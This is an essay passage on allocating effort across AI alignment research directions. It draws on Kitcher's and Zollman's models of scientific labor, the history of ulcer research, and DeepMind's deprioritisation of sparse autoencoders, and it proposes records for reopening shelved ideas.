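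A broad portfolio matters most when many ideas look plausible but few of them work, which is how many people see alignment. This fits the finding that varied starting points helped AI agents on a problem where published methods did badly, but made no clear difference where good methods already existed.

The formula assumes that a group recognises a good direction once it has tried it. If the test often fails workable ideas, the group has to try more directions or test each one more thoroughly. If a critic has some skill at picking out promising directions, the group can start with those and expect to try fewer. The group should also count only directions that really differ, because thirty-seven versions of training on human feedback would not give it a 90% chance of success.

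### Why a field needs people on the less favoured idea

A single group can plan how broadly to search, but a field has no manager to do this. If all its researchers independently choose the most promising approach, they may all choose the same one. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all use X-ray images because they agree that these are more likely to reveal the structure than building models by hand. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

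In one version of his mathematics, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability

p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ)

Here p is the method's potential, the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff, and k describes how quickly extra people bring it towards that potential. If N people are available and at most one of two methods can succeed, the best number to put on the first is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

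Suppose there are 20 researchers, the favoured method has a potential of 60% and the other 30%, and k is 0.2. The best division is 12 and 8, which gives a 79% chance of success. If all 20 work on the favoured method, the chance is only 59%, because the last few people add very little. If both methods could succeed, independently, the best division would be 13 and 7, which would raise the chance of success from 59% to 66%.

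A small field with hard problems may still do better to put everyone on one method. If k were 0.02 in this example, every researcher should work on the favoured method, because it would still have far too few people. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers before they make much progress. A lone researcher on a neglected method of this kind adds almost nothing, and a whole laboratory may have to switch to it together to give it a fair chance.

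Kitcher also argues that selfish researchers can divide their work better than high-minded ones. If everyone wants the prize for solving the problem, some will choose the less promising method to face fewer rivals. In the example with 20 researchers, where only one method can succeed, nobody would want to switch once 15 were on the favoured method and 5 on the other. That split would give a 76% chance of success, close to the best possible. Alignment funders could encourage the same behaviour by rewarding whoever makes a neglected approach work.

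#### Zollman's model and its critics

Shared information can also make a field too uniform. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) models scientists who learn from each other's results. In the set-up, as described in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), each scientist chooses between an old method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, without knowing whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, they use the method they currently prefer, then update their beliefs from their own results and their neighbours'.

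If every scientist sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck with the new method can persuade the whole field to give it up, and nobody then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few others, somebody is more likely to keep trying the new method long enough to show that it is better. Stubborn initial beliefs have a similar effect. But when Zollman combined stubbornness with limited information, the scientists never reached agreement, so he thinks a field needs diversity only for a time.

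Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many other values and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is very hard, with few researchers, little data in each round and a tiny difference between the methods. Otherwise, it slows everyone down. In a recent survey of such models, *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), Zollman agrees that diversity matters mainly on difficult problems, and warns that preserving it can delay agreement and divide a community into hostile camps. In several experiments, groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they saw less of each other's work.

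The model's best-known historical example is also doubtful. Bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, but for decades doctors blamed acid. In the usual account, doctors gave up the bacterial theory because of a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, who found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, using a method unsuited to detecting the kind that causes ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had abandoned the theory before he published. If so, the rapid spread of his result can't have led them to abandon it.

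Alignment may well be hard enough for Zollman's effect to occur, since it has few researchers and noisy experiments. But the effect is a poor reason to keep results secret. Rosenstock and colleagues found that it also shrinks when researchers collect more data before changing their minds, so larger experiments could give the same protection without secrecy. Funders can also pay one group to continue with an unpopular idea for a fixed period, whatever the others report.

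### Two examples from alignment research

AE Studio's "neglected approaches" programme deliberately puts people on less favoured ideas. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, it assigns its engineers to help theorists and looks for "negative alignment taxes", methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Companies would have a commercial reason to adopt such methods.

This is also a filter, and its errors won't be random. A method that made models much safer but slightly less capable would do badly in a search for negative taxes, however neglected it was. The programme therefore adds variety to the field's portfolio but doesn't replace a random check of rejected ideas. Its published papers can't show how many ideas it tried and dropped, and other funders would need that number to judge whether neglected ideas are unusually good value.

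Google DeepMind's interpretability team faced the opposite decision, about an idea that was already popular. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, ideally find one *feature* for each concept a model uses, with only a few features active at a time. In an earlier progress update, the team described scaling them up to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why the team was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority.

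They had reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks, the autoencoders should already make something new possible. They tested them on detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that hadn't appeared in training, because they expected autoencoders to have an advantage there. They compared the results with those of a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's raw internal activity.

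The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector using a single feature from the autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar tricks, where the team had expected it to do better. The team also trained the autoencoders further on chat data, in case their original training had included too little conversation, but this closed only about half the gap.

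Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, and they also cited disappointing results from other projects on probing, unlearning and steering models. In one of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even where the autoencoders had first looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers write that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" until they found a stronger method to compare against. Their project wasn't fully independent of Smith and colleagues' work, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

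The tool had one clear success, when it showed that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have learned to look for question marks. Smith and colleagues kept it for jobs like this and still saw value in research on its limitations. They moved on to comparing models before and after training, studying models built to be deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length.

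The team pruned carefully. It tested the tool on a useful task, used a strong comparison and tried to repair the tool before judging it. It also didn't tell everyone else to stop working on it. The weakest part was the condition for returning to the tool, which was either an important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the tool's core problems. Two people could easily disagree about whether either had happened.

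Later evidence mostly supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. But this result is about current versions of autoencoders. Smith and colleagues had stressed how hard it is to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and pointed to a new variant that had already reduced two of the known problems.

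### Shelving a proposal so that it can return

A group that shelves a proposal should record which version it is dropping, why, and what observation would make it reconsider. The records for four ideas might look like this.

| Idea | Reason for dropping it | What would reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Proofs that the formula violates the requirements for accepting shutdown | A change to the requirements that the proofs relied on |
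| Debate, after a test with a weak critic | The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers | A critic that clearly outperforms the judge |
| Sparse autoencoders for detecting harmful requests | Linear probes did better on unfamiliar tricks | A detector using 20 features or fewer that matches the linear probe on the same test |
| The slow starter in the halving example | Last place after one unit of work | Funding for three units, or evidence that similar methods improve with tuning |

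The history of ulcer research shows why the reason for dropping an idea matters. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. One influential theory placed the source of the infection in the teeth and tonsils. These failures were evidence against particular versions of the bacterial theory, but researchers lost interest in every version.

According to Radomski and colleagues, A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients before Palmer's study, and had warned that the staining method he later used was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper. A note to "reopen if a suitable stain shows bacteria in ulcer patients" would have given somebody a reason to follow up their finding. The theory didn't revive until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified the bacterium responsible.

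Somebody also has to check the conditions. The code and data from a failed experiment can help, because they can be reused to test later versions of the method. Smith and colleagues planned to use their task this way if sparse autoencoders failed it. An AI agent could rerun such a test with little effort whenever a better model or a new version of the method appeared. If no program can check a condition, a named person should check it on a set date. A fixed review date is useful even when a program can do the checking, because the people who wrote the condition may not have thought of the observation that would change their minds.

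No record will help if the critics are wrong in a way they don't suspect, so the group should also test a few rejected proposals at random. In the running example, if each test costs 2 units, testing seven of the 68 proposals that one critic rejects loses about 10 units on average, or 6% of the 160 that the group gains by following the critic. If each test costs 0.2 units, testing those seven produces a small net gain.

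A sample this small can't give a precise error rate, but groups could learn faster by pooling their results, as long as they recorded their critics' verdicts the same way. A success among the sampled rejects would also be worth investigating for its own sake. If the critics had dropped that proposal because of a premise they had also used against a dozen others, the group should reopen those cases too.
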